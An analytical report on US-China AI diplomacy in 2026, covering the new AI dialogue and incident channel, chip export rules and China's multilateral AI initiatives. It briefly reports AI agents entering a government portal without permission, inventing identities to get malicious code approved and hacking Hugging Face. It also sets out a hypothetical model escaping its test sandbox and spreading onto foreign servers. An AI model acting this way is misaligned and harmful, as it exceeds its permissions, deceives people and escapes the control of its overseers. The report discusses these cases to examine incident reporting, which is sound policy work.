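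The new arrangement has two advantages. He Lifeng, a vice premier and Politburo member, is far senior to Yang Tao and can get several ministries to act. The trade teams also meet more often. They have held eight rounds since early 2025, according to the Commerce Ministry's explanation of the results, *商务部美大司负责人解读第八轮中美经贸磋商成果* (2026), while the Geneva group met once.

AI is a small part of the trade agenda in the same document. It is seventh of ten headings, which also include coal, farm goods and direct flights, and it gets three sentences. For a new working group on agriculture, the ministry names the lead agency on each side and says regulators will take part, but for AI it names He Lifeng and Bessent and no technical agency. Using the trade mechanism also exposes the AI talks to trade disputes. The tariff truce now runs only to January 10, 2027, and if it collapsed, the same officials would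 have to keep the AI talks going while fighting over tariffs.

### What the two governments published

The White House published its account of the results on September 25 in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's State Council published a list of results in English the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an International Business Times article reposted by ChinaTechNews, quotes the AI passages from both. China's Commerce Ministry published an explanation on September 28.

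| | White House, September 25 | State Council in English, September 26 | Commerce Ministry in Chinese, September 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue | 人工智能对话 ("AI dialogue") |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree" on establishing it | They agreed to establish it and held the first session |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same | The same |
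| Next meeting | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" | 今年11月底前 ("before the end of November this year") |
| Incidents | A bilateral channel for "SI incidents" | A bilateral channel for "AI incidents" | A channel for AI incidents |

Apart from the name and the date, the English passages are so alike that the negotiators must have worked from a common text. The difference in name is deliberate, since Beijing has not adopted Trump's term.

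The difference in dates is probably a drafting accident. Read strictly, "by November" means the officials had to meet in October, before November began, while "in November" rules October out. The Commerce Ministry's Chinese wording allows either month and is most likely what both sides meant. Under all three versions, the deadline passed no later than November 30.

Human control does not appear in any of the three passages. Xi raised it twice with Trump on September 24, but it is missing from the closest thing the governments have to a joint text on civilian AI, published a day or two later. They agreed to exchange views. Their delegations had the same mandate in Geneva, but "benefits" are now named beside risks, which lets each side bring up whatever it likes. Almost at once, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned in a post that international dialogue "cannot be allowed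 to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

The incident channel is the only new item in the texts. China first mentioned it publicly on September 26, six days after Bessent proposed it to He Lifeng. The Lima sentence on nuclear weapons took more than a year. The channel probably moved faster because the governments agreed on so little about how it would work.

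### What the incident channel is for

Bessent has given two reasons for wanting it. In September he told reporters that moving "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers was very important. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said in a speech in New York on November 10 that the wider dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems," and that the two sides had agreed to set up a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents. The Russian state agency Sputnik reported in Chinese that he described the channel in the speech as still under construction.

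In September 2026 Washington and Beijing agreed on a hotline, but neither has published a commitment to use it. The United States and the Soviet Union similarly set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, but did not promise until 1971 to notify each other immediately of an accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon.

The two governments also haven't decided what counts as an incident. Stan notes that the White House fact sheet doesn't define the word, and the Chinese texts don't either. Bessent's September proposal covered national security events, but in November he spoke of "serious" incidents, which could be a broader category. Three cases from the summer of 2026 show why the definition matters. An OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal without permission. An Anthropic model invented identities and tried to persuade real people to approve malicious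 code. OpenAI models also hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. Under a wide definition, Washington would have called Beijing, its main rival, three times in a few months to report embarrassing failures by American companies. None of the known targets was Chinese, and a narrow definition would have given Washington no reason to call about any of them.

The time allowed for a warning and its content are also undecided. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that the public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. On the Chinese side, candidates include the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, the internet regulator, and the national computer emergency response center that helped write China's AI safety framework. The choice matters because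 a diplomat might not understand a warning, and an engineer at the response center might not be able to get it to the leadership.

A crisis line also works only if someone answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon off its coast, the Chinese defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart, although the two militaries had a secure line for such moments. At the 2026 summit, the two countries separately agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Neither government has explained which line it would use to report an AI failure in a weapon.

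Anthropic and OpenAI have asked for more than this. Roytburg reports that their chief executives, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, spoke to the UN Security Council on September 23. Altman called for fast, shared reporting of incidents. Amodei wanted governments to begin with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify each other's promises, and then set up a global alert system. Washington and Beijing have started with alerts between their two countries and have skipped verification.

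### The agenda that Yuyuan Tantian proposed

The fullest Chinese discussion of these gaps comes from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster. Its post, reprinted by 华尔街见闻 as *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, draws on conversations with an unnamed person involved in the Chinese side of the negotiations, a former OpenAI engineer, a California state senator and participants in unofficial US-China talks. The account is semi-official at best, and no ministry is responsible for what it publishes, but foreign analysts read it because it seems to have good access to Chinese negotiators.

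The post sets out three "realistic directions" for the November talks:

- The two sides should work out common categories and grades of AI risk, starting with what makes a risk "major" and which kinds of model behavior amount to serious loss of control.
- They should settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens if a government fails to report.
- They should place AI governance in a broader framework of exchange, with China taking a full part and more countries having a voice.

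The post cites the person close to the negotiations only for the explanation that time had been very short in September, so the two countries planned to take up specific issues in November. It then lists the three directions without attributing them to a source. The summary that 华尔街见闻 printed above the post makes a much stronger claim, calling them "three core topics" on which the November dialogue "will focus." Neither government has published an agenda.

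The first two items are still useful evidence of how people near the Chinese talks understand the problem. Both start from loss of control, which neither outcome text mentions. The post says that if a model escaped, for example, both governments would need to know the facts immediately. It argues that without reports there would be no record of cases from which to learn how the risks develop. It also proposes consequences for a government that fails to report, which goes well beyond anything Bessent has described. Grading risks would suit China because its standards committee is already drafting a domestic grading system that it could bring to the talks.

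The US government is less likely to accept the third item than the others. The post refers to a broader framework of "China-US exchange" and, in the next sentence, to hearing from more countries. If that means inviting other governments into the discussion, it is close to what Kratsios had ruled out.

California State Senator Jerry McNerney, one of the account's American contacts, told it that Washington might move slowly and that California could go first, building trust and institutions that others could adopt later. California is home to most of the leading American AI companies, so its reporting rules could matter a great deal, but a state can't run a national security warning line to Beijing.

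### Did the November round take place?

There is no public record that it did. As of December 5, 2026, neither government appears to have announced a date, place, list of participants or result.

Some reports gave the impression that the dialogue had already begun. In Sputnik's Chinese report of the November 10 speech, Bessent says that the United States has started a "new round" (新一轮) of AI dialogue with China. The agency's English report, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), has "a new dialogue," and the other English accounts of the speech agree. Most likely, Bessent was referring to the dialogue announced in September, and a translator rendered "a new dialogue" as "a new round."

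Bessent's plans for the talks were more specific than the September texts. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping the technology subject to human judgment. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) linked this work to the Trump-Xi meeting planned for the following week in Shenzhen, and Bessent said the meeting would advance the dialogue. On November 17, two days before the leaders met, EconoTimes still described the AI talks as due.

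When the leaders then met, Xi asked for stronger "communication and coordination" on AI safety, but the Chinese readout does not mention a session of the dialogue. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the presidents had agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI. BigGo is a news aggregator, and neither the Chinese readout nor Bessent's account of the meeting mentions such an agreement. When Bessent listed the trip's achievements for CNBC on November 20, he talked about military decisions. AsiaOne's report of the interview does not mention a round of AI talks or the incident channel.

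He Lifeng and Bessent may have discussed AI in Shenzhen without calling it a round of talks. The White House had promised only a next "exchange," and a conversation on the sidelines of the summit would count as one. Beijing was also slow to confirm AI discussions in May. But in September Chinese state media reported the AI talks within a day, and a session that met the promised deadline would have been an easy success to announce.

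A postponement seems more likely, because the dialogue is part of trade talks that were themselves running late. Trump's officials had said before the trip that they would have no agreements to announce from the new Board of Trade, and AsiaOne reports that the tariff cuts and the future of the truce would probably wait for the next leaders' meeting. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the presidents were warm toward each other but that the disputes over AI chips remained unresolved.

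Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. He Lifeng and Bessent will have to prepare the trade side of that meeting, an obvious opportunity to hold the missing round of AI talks or set a new date for it. If the summit also passes without a round, the two governments will have held one in the seven months since the presidents agreed to start the dialogue.

### If a model escaped tonight

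Suppose an American company is testing an unreleased model, and the model finds a flaw in the software that isolates its test environment. It reaches the internet and starts running copies of itself on rented servers in several countries. Some of the copies break into a cloud company's servers in Hangzhou to get more computing power.

The channel connects governments, so it does not require an American company that notices a problem to tell anyone. Whether the US government hears within an hour or a week depends on American law and on how frightened the company's managers are.

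Suppose they call at once. An official in Washington then has to decide whether this is an incident. Under Bessent's September test, an incident has to be a national security event, and so far the only known facts are a software flaw and some unexplained activity on rented servers. The official could reasonably wait for more information. An official in Beijing who had read Yuyuan Tantian would already expect a call, because Yuyuan Tantian treats the escape itself as the trigger.

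If Washington does decide to warn Beijing, it then has to work out whom to contact. Treasury Secretary Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead the dialogue, but they are the wrong officials to receive a list of compromised servers. Without a named office on duty in each country, the warning would probably go through an embassy and be delayed by hours.

Meanwhile, engineers in Hangzhou have found an intruder coming from American addresses. They report it, and Chinese officials have to consider whether US intelligence is attacking them. The channel could help most at this point. A prompt message that an American test has gone wrong, with times and addresses that the engineers can check against their own logs, would give Beijing a reason not to strike back. Bessent says the dialogue is meant to prevent this kind of misunderstanding.

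Beijing would still have to believe the message. It could confirm that the intrusion happened as described but not that it was an accident, and a government that had launched a real attack would have good reason to send the same message. Trust would depend on whether the two sides had already exchanged smaller, more routine warnings. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) says in its full title that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking," and one session in September is not enough to establish one.

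The Chinese engineers would next want help. Server addresses would be easy to share, but details of the flaw that let the model out would be harder, because they would show a rival how to break into every other company that uses the same software. The model would be the most useful to study, but Washington would almost certainly refuse to hand it over. The governments have not agreed on any of this, so officials would have to bargain while the copies spread. The engineers might do better on their own. According to Roytburg, when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, the safeguards on closed American models blocked Hugging Face's attempts to use them in its defense, so it used an open-source model from China instead.

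Stopping the copies requires server owners to shut them down. Each government can order this on its own territory, but the September agreement doesn't require either to do so at the other's request. The agreement wouldn't cover a copy running in Malaysia, and neither side would have to warn the Malaysian government.

It is harder to decide which government should give the warning if a Chinese open-source model escapes from a computer in Texas where an American customer was running it. According to EconoTimes, Bessent wants each side to be able to warn the other about serious incidents involving "its models." Under that rule, Beijing would have to give the warning, but it has no means of knowing what happened in Texas. If responsibility depended instead on where the escape happened, Washington would have to report a Chinese product's failure to China, and the company that built the model might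 be the only one able to explain what went wrong.

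## What does China ask of the United States in return?

China asks the United States to ease its export controls on AI chips, stop stretching "national security" to cover ordinary trade, treat China as an equal, and stop forming technology groups that leave China out. Chinese officials raised all these points within eight days in November 2026, around Xi's meeting with Trump in Shenzhen. They said Washington's newest chip rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed, and they threatened countermeasures. But they did not make cooperation on AI safety depend on any of these demands, and Xi asked Trump for closer coordination on the day the rule took effect.

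### The slogans in plain words

The broadest complaint is that Washington "overstretches the concept of national security" (泛化国家安全概念). Chinese officials who use the phrase say the United States cites national security to restrict goods and companies that pose no real threat. They don't deny that a government may restrict some trade to protect itself. Xi used the phrase in Shanghai in July. On November 12, when a reporter asked about American chips for China, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning repeated it and also condemned "discriminatory lists" (歧视性清单), according to National Business Daily (2026). She presumably meant US blacklists such as the Commerce Department's Entity List, which names organizations that American companies generally need a license to supply.

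Neither Xi nor Mao explained the limits of legitimate security. Beijing defines its own security broadly, since Xi's "holistic" approach to national security covers culture, food and data as well as defense.

The charge of "abusing export controls" (滥用出口管制) is narrower. It amounts to a demand that Washington loosen particular rules, above all those on advanced chips, since China has export controls of its own and could hardly object to them as such. In October 2025 it announced controls on rare earths that would have applied even to some goods made abroad with Chinese materials, but it suspended them after the Busan summit.

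Under Biden, Jake Sullivan used the phrase "small yard, high fence" (小院高墙) to describe strict controls (the fence) on a small number of sensitive technologies (the yard). Chinese officials then used it as a criticism, arguing that the controls keep expanding to more technologies. In Lima in 2024, Xi told Biden that such a policy was not how a major country should behave. The phrase is missing from the Chinese replies of November 2026, perhaps because the administration that coined it has left office.

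The demand for equality appears in the new description of the whole relationship. In Shenzhen, Xi said the relationship rests on 尊重、公平、对等, which Xinhua translates as "respect, fairness and reciprocity." 对等 can also mean parity between parties of equal rank. In September the White House had announced a "fair and reciprocal relationship with China," so both governments can use nearly the same words. Trump usually applies "reciprocal" to tariffs and market access. Beijing can also take it to mean that neither power should decide what technology the other may have.

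### What ten countries signed in San Francisco

In the last slogan, China objects to "closed and exclusive small circles" (封闭排他的小圈子), meaning groups of American partners that exclude China. Mao used it on November 16, the day after the United States and other governments signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity.

Reports differ on who signed the San Francisco Declaration and what it covers. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), citing the Financial Times, describes a group of nine governments that would protect AI technologies and supply networks from risks involving China. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), based on the US State Department's press release, lists ten: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the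 United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The State Department's list is better evidence because the department convened the meeting.

The declaration concerns the supply chains behind AI. The signatories agreed on a common way to identify sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure that need protection. Sensitive technologies include software, materials, know-how and manufacturing capacity that a hostile actor might steal or buy. Critical infrastructure includes ports, energy networks and communications systems. The signatories also proposed five working groups, on innovation policy, adoption of AI, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and security and resilience. The State Department's description does not address keeping AI systems under human control.

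The signatories did not name China, as Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) points out, and did not say how they would carry out their commitments. But they mentioned economic coercion, "non-market" practices and illicit technology transfers, which are standard American complaints about China. The Financial Times' interpretation is therefore reasonable, although the text is more general.

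The declaration came out of Pax Silica, a US-led effort to secure the supply chains for AI. Seven countries signed its first declaration, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). When the effort began in December 2025, the State Department said it was "not about isolating others," as LatestLY reported. But at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg introduced Pax Silica as an answer to "opponents" who use supply chains for political coercion. Mao had grounds for calling Pax Silica exclusive, because a coalition of "aligned partners" against unnamed opponents excludes other countries by design.

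A reporter asked Mao whether the agreement would affect the coming summit. She replied that AI is the common wealth of all humanity (全人类的共同财富), that nobody should divide it along ideological lines, and that all sides should work together on its development and governance. On the summit, she said only that the two sides were in communication.

Chinese media also described the agreement in different ways. In the China News Service report carried by Hangzhou's city news site (2026), the reporter asks about an agreement on AI-related supply chains. In state television's version, printed by Yicai (2026), the question is about a "declaration" on AI. A reader who saw only the second version could easily conclude that ten countries had tried to write rules for AI without China. Mao's answer encourages the same mistake because she talked about governance, while the signatories were mainly concerned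 with who can obtain, own and disrupt the technology.

### The chip rule

Later on November 16, the US Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), put a new rule on public display. The United States already banned sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company could rent computing time on the same chips in, say, a Malaysian data center and use them over the internet. According to BIS (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the existing restrictions this way.

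According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, the rule requires a supplier to get a license before sending advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it knows the center will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance," a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H200 chip scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them, while developers of the largest models use many thousands.

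Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a license, until mid-February 2027. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned buyers. It covers Singapore even though Singapore had signed the San Francisco Declaration the day before.

*Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026) says the rule took effect immediately. Morrison Foerster gives the effective date as November 19, when the government formally published the rule. Xi and Trump met the same day.

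China's Commerce and Foreign Ministries both responded to the rule on November 17. The Commerce Ministry's spokesperson accused Washington of overstretching national security, abusing export controls and interfering in normal trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries, according to the text in National Business Daily. The spokesperson asked the United States to return to consultation and promised countermeasures if it "insists on having its own way" (一意孤行). Guo Jiakun of the Foreign Ministry called the rule typical "economic coercion" and "long-arm jurisdiction," Yicai reported. "Long-arm jurisdiction" means applying American law to business outside the United States.

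That charge has a clear basis, because the rule can prevent a Malaysian company from serving a Chinese customer. China's own suspended rare earth rules would have applied abroad in a similar way. The ten signatories had complained of economic coercion two days earlier, so each side was accusing the other of it.

Both ministries also said that the rule departed from a consensus between the two countries. The Commerce Ministry said the presidents had reached that consensus, but neither ministry identified the promise that Washington had broken. Trade Representative Greer had said in September that chip controls were not part of the talks. TMTPost (2026) reports that on November 13 a Bloomberg journalist asked Mao whether the limits then under discussion would violate the trade truce. Mao replied that China opposed the abuse of export controls and that both sides should carry out what the leaders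 had agreed, but she did not call the limits a violation.

### Conditions or complaints?

A demand is a condition if China will withhold something until Washington meets it, and a complaint if China objects but carries on as before. By that test, the demand about chips was a complaint in Shenzhen. The Chinese readout doesn't mention chips or export controls, and Xi states no condition in his sentence about coordinating on AI safety. On trade, he asks the two sides to resolve each other's concerns. He also wants them to lengthen the list of areas for cooperation, shorten the list of problems, and manage disagreements that cannot be resolved at once.

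Xi was firmer about Taiwan, saying that the United States must keep "doing the right thing" there to avoid major setbacks in the relationship. This is the readout's only explicit warning that a dispute could damage the whole relationship.

China has carried out such a warning before. In July 2024 the Foreign Ministry said it was putting off the next round of talks with the United States on arms control and nonproliferation, which included nuclear risks, because Washington kept selling arms to Taiwan. It blamed the United States and said Washington had to respect China's core interests and create the conditions for dialogue. The two countries had held one round, in November 2023, and did not hold another before Biden left office.

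| | Nuclear talks, 2024 | AI talks, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dispute | US arms sales to Taiwan | US limits on advanced chips |
| China's announcement | The next round is off for now | Countermeasures if Washington persists; no mention of the AI dialogue |
| What Washington would have to do | Respect China's core interests and create the conditions for talks | Return to consultation |
| What happened to the talks | No second round under Biden | A first session in September, under the existing chip controls; no public record of the round due in November |

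Taiwan matters more to Beijing than chips do, which explains some of the difference. Beijing also gave up little by stopping the nuclear talks, because Washington wanted them more and was seeking greater openness about China's much smaller but growing arsenal. The AI dialogue, by contrast, treats China as one of two leading powers and is part of a trade process that China wants to protect. In September Beijing agreed to the incident channel even though the United States had not lifted its chip controls.

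The missing November round is the best reason to doubt that the chip demand is only a complaint, since Beijing may have let the round lapse in protest without announcing it. Delay in the wider trade talks remains the likelier explanation. A boycott puts little pressure on anyone who doesn't know about it, and in 2024 China publicly announced its decision and the reason. Other contacts also continued: according to Ng, the two governments held the first meeting of their new Board of Trade by video on November 13, and China's Commerce Ministry publicized it on November 19, two days after threatening countermeasures.

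China could still make the complaint a condition of the AI dialogue. The tariff truce expires on January 10, 2027, and the license deadline for data centers follows about five weeks later. If Chinese companies then lose access to chips they now rent, China's leaders will have a stronger reason to retaliate, and the AI dialogue is an easy target. According to BIS, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the chip rule and directed its release. Treasury Secretary Bessent also leads the American side of the AI talks.

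Chinese complaints can influence U.S. policy even when Beijing attaches no threat to them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick came under pressure over delays in restricting Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that investigators suspect of diverting chips to China. According to ABC News, Trump suggested that Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing and added that he understood "both sides of it."

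### The American reply

American officials defend the controls first as a matter of security. According to BIS, the United States wants the world to adopt its technology for legitimate commercial purposes but must prevent others from using sensitive technology to threaten it. On this view, the new rule only closes a loophole in the existing controls and does not expand them. That is true of the limit on remote access but less true of the license requirement for five more countries, which also affects buyers who have nothing to do with China.

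Bessent went further in his CNBC interview on November 20, arguing that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks, AsiaOne reported. He also said that the United States wants to "de-risk," not separate the two economies, and that the H200 remains the most advanced chip China can buy, under license. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* describes this policy as a "moving gap," in which Washington sells older chips and concentrates on staying ahead.

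Bessent says China has ordered few H200s because it is trying to develop its own chips. He has an interest in playing down the effect of the controls, but if he is right, Beijing's demand is about the principle that Washington should not decide which chips Chinese companies may use, as well as about buying American hardware.

The argument for a US lead has some merit. Defenders with better models can find and repair weaknesses before attackers exploit them, and a country that is well ahead can spend longer on testing. But a lead does not keep a country's own systems under control, as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models showed, and the Americans also have a reason to hurry if they want to preserve a narrow lead.

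China's most direct published answer has little authority. It is a short commentary in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026). The commentary argues that excluding China will raise costs, slow innovation and deprive American companies of markets. It calls the declaration "a shackle on development" and says the United States cannot keep its lead by excluding China. These arguments are mainly economic, so an American official could accept all of them and still think security justifies excluding China.

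Beijing is not known to have answered Bessent's charge about cyberattacks. It usually responds to hacking accusations by saying that China opposes all cyberattacks and is itself a victim of them, and it often accuses the United States in turn. It could make a better argument from Xi's offer in September to fight "misuse and abuse" jointly. In AsiaOne's account, Bessent did not say who was using the Chinese models. If criminals are behind the attacks, Xi's offer covers them, and chip controls cannot take back a model that people have already downloaded.

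One part of the chip rule could help keep AI under human control. ABC News reports that overseas data centers serving companies from China and several other countries will have to identify their end users. Investigators tracing an escaped model across rented servers would need the same kind of record. The two Chinese ministries rejected the whole rule, though China could support such record-keeping for customers of every nationality while still opposing the limits on Chinese customers.

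## How does a duty shared by two powers fit with China's call for all countries to govern AI?

On September 15, 2026, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun told reporters that no single country or company could find effective solutions for AI on its own. He said all countries should build a system of governance together, with the United Nations as the main channel, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). Nine days later, Xi said beside Trump that their two countries had the capability and responsibility to keep AI under human control.

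The two statements don't contradict each other outright, since "no single country" leaves room for two. But a special duty also gives those two countries power. If Washington and Beijing agree on what counts as a serious AI incident, or on how companies should test a model before release, other governments will find it hard to use a different standard, even though they had no say in setting this one.

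### What China asks of every country

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at a Belt and Road Forum in October 2023. China's ambassador sent it to the UN secretary-general days later, as the United Nations' *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023) shows. In the English text, published by its Ministry of Foreign Affairs as *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), China calls for all countries to have equal rights to develop and use AI, "regardless of their size, strength, or social system." China also opposes "exclusive groups" that hold others back and supports discussions within the UN on creating an international institution to govern AI. Only one sentence gives major countries a special duty, asking them in particular to be prudent about military AI.

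In 2024 China turned part of this program into a UN General Assembly resolution on AI capacity-building, which means helping countries acquire the computers, data, skills and institutions they need to use and govern AI. The Assembly adopted it on July 1 without a vote. The resolution covers only civilian AI and, like most Assembly resolutions, does not bind governments.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) followed in July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. It comes closer to the idea of a special duty. Under the plan, "leading countries in AI" should take "concrete actions" for developing countries, such as building infrastructure, setting up joint laboratories and training people. This is a duty to help others catch up, whereas Xi described to Trump a duty to prevent harm. The plan also calls for governments to share information about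 safety threats, but it uses the older language of "controllability" and leaves out human control.

The phrase returned in July 2026, when Xi used it in his Shanghai speech and the organizers repeated it in the closing document. Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) gives the full text, which has more on safety than any earlier document. It asks leading AI companies to develop their models prudently and add guardrails. It also says that AI agents should have clear limits on what they may decide, and that people should be able to trace the agents' actions.

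More than 100 countries and international organizations attended the conference, but the chair's statement is the host's summary and names no signatories. China also released two action plans there, one on cooperation and development and the other on ethics. Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that the National Development and Reform Commission and other Chinese departments issued the first, which includes measures on data, computing power and open-source development. That plan is therefore a Chinese program for working with foreigners, although Wei and colleagues call such documents "international public goods" in their Xinhua commentary.

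| Text | Who joined | Wording on safety and control |
|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | China alone | Developers should ensure that AI "always remains under human control" |
| UN capacity-building resolution, July 2024 | The General Assembly, without a vote; more than 140 co-sponsors, including the United States | Safe, secure and trustworthy civilian AI |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | No signatories | "Controllability," risk testing, shared information on threats |
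| Agreement on the World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | 29 countries at the signing; 38 founding members by November | AI that develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction" |
| Chair's Statement, July 2026 | No signatories | Governments and others should ensure that AI "always remains under human control" |

These documents are mostly about development, with much less on safety, whereas Xi's remarks to Trump in 2026 were mostly about danger. China talks to developing countries mainly about access to AI, and to the United States mainly about the risks.

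### The organization in Shanghai

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Foreign Minister Wang Yi and representatives of 28 other countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The Standing Committee of China's legislature approved the agreement on November 6, according to the text carried by Beijing Daily. Three days later, Guo said that China was the first country to ratify it and that work to set up the organization was continuing, Xinhua reported in Chinese.

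WAICO will have a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). SESEC listed 37 members, among them Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Iran. No European Union country is on the list, and neither is India, Japan or any other country that signed the San Francisco Declaration in November. A Chinese research center estimated that the members cover nearly half of the world's territory and population, but their share of the population is closer to two-fifths, and China makes up a large part of it.

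In July Xinhua listed three priorities for WAICO: capacity-building, matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and supporting the UN. Safety is not one of them. In the same report, Xinhua said that joining would not put "unnecessary" limits (不必要的约束和限制) on governments' own AI development or affect their cooperation with third parties. That should attract members, but it also suggests that WAICO will not stop anyone from building a dangerous system. China still does its detailed work on safety at home, where regulators released a third version of the AI Safety Governance Framework on September 14.

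WAICO also complicates China's claim that the UN should be at the center. In its 2023 Initiative, China favored discussing a new institution "within the United Nations framework." But WAICO operates outside the UN system, as Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) points out. In its 2025 white paper on arms control, China criticized others for trying to replace the UN platform.

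China answers that the organization follows the UN Charter and will help the UN do its work. Secretary-General António Guterres gave this some support by attending the signing and calling WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). SESEC is more skeptical, suggesting that WAICO can be read as part of a long effort to shape an alternative to existing rules. It leaves open whether members will adopt Chinese-led standards. Much depends on how the Council votes and who pays for the Secretariat.

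### Where Washington and Beijing have joined the same texts

The two governments have sometimes supported the same international statement on AI. In November 2023, two weeks before the Woodside summit, both signed the Bletchley Declaration at a meeting in Britain, along with 26 other countries and the European Union. The signatories warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent." China had therefore signed a warning about loss of control well before Xi raised the subject in public.

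The Bletchley signatories also said that those who develop the most powerful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe. Xi also based responsibility on capability at the White House, but he applied the argument to countries instead of developers. China's delegate at Bletchley, Vice Minister of Science and Technology Wu Zhaohui, stressed that countries of every size have equal rights to develop and use AI. China thus made both arguments at one meeting, apparently seeing no conflict between them.

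In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted a resolution led by the United States on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, with China among more than 120 co-sponsors. That July the United States co-sponsored China's resolution on capacity-building. Each government had supported the other on its main concern. Neither gave up much, because the resolutions created no binding duties, but Biden and Xi mentioned this support in Lima as a sign of progress.

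There has been less of this since. The 2026 Chair's Statement asks countries to keep carrying out the Chinese-led resolution and doesn't mention the American-led one. The two countries still meet in wider forums such as APEC. At a forum China hosted in Chengdu on July 24, APEC members reaffirmed their commitment to cooperating on AI, as recorded in APEC's *Statement on Promoting AI Development in the Asia-Pacific Region* (2026).

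The United States also took part at working level in the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which brought all 193 member states to Geneva in July. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the US representative stressed adoption and economic growth.

### Where they part

White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios told a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, "We totally reject global governance of AI," as quoted in The Star's *UN touts panel for 'human control' of AI at global summit* (2026). Trump has since said much the same at the UN and in Shenzhen. This gives Beijing a practical reason for having two sets of talks, because it has to seek any AI safety agreement with the present US government outside the institutions it says should be in charge.

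The Trump administration joins international groups when it likes their purpose. In June it brought 34 other countries into a joint statement on AI opportunity, which Tanner and colleagues describe as pro-growth. It objects to rules that other governments could use to restrain American companies.

Two meetings in Paris show that China is selective as well. In February 2025 China was one of dozens of countries that signed a summit statement promising an "open," "inclusive" and "ethical" approach to AI. The United States and Britain refused, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. On November 9, 2026, President Emmanuel Macron hosted another meeting, which produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Neither China nor the United States signed it, although US Treasury Secretary Bessent took part in the talks.

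China could have agreed with much of the Paris Call. In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories refer to "common responsibility" and say that no state, company or international organization can manage all the risks alone, which is close to what Guo had said in September. They also call for quick results on incident reporting, the subject of the agreement between Washington and Beijing. Six countries signed: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, lists ten companies that also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft but no Chinese companies.

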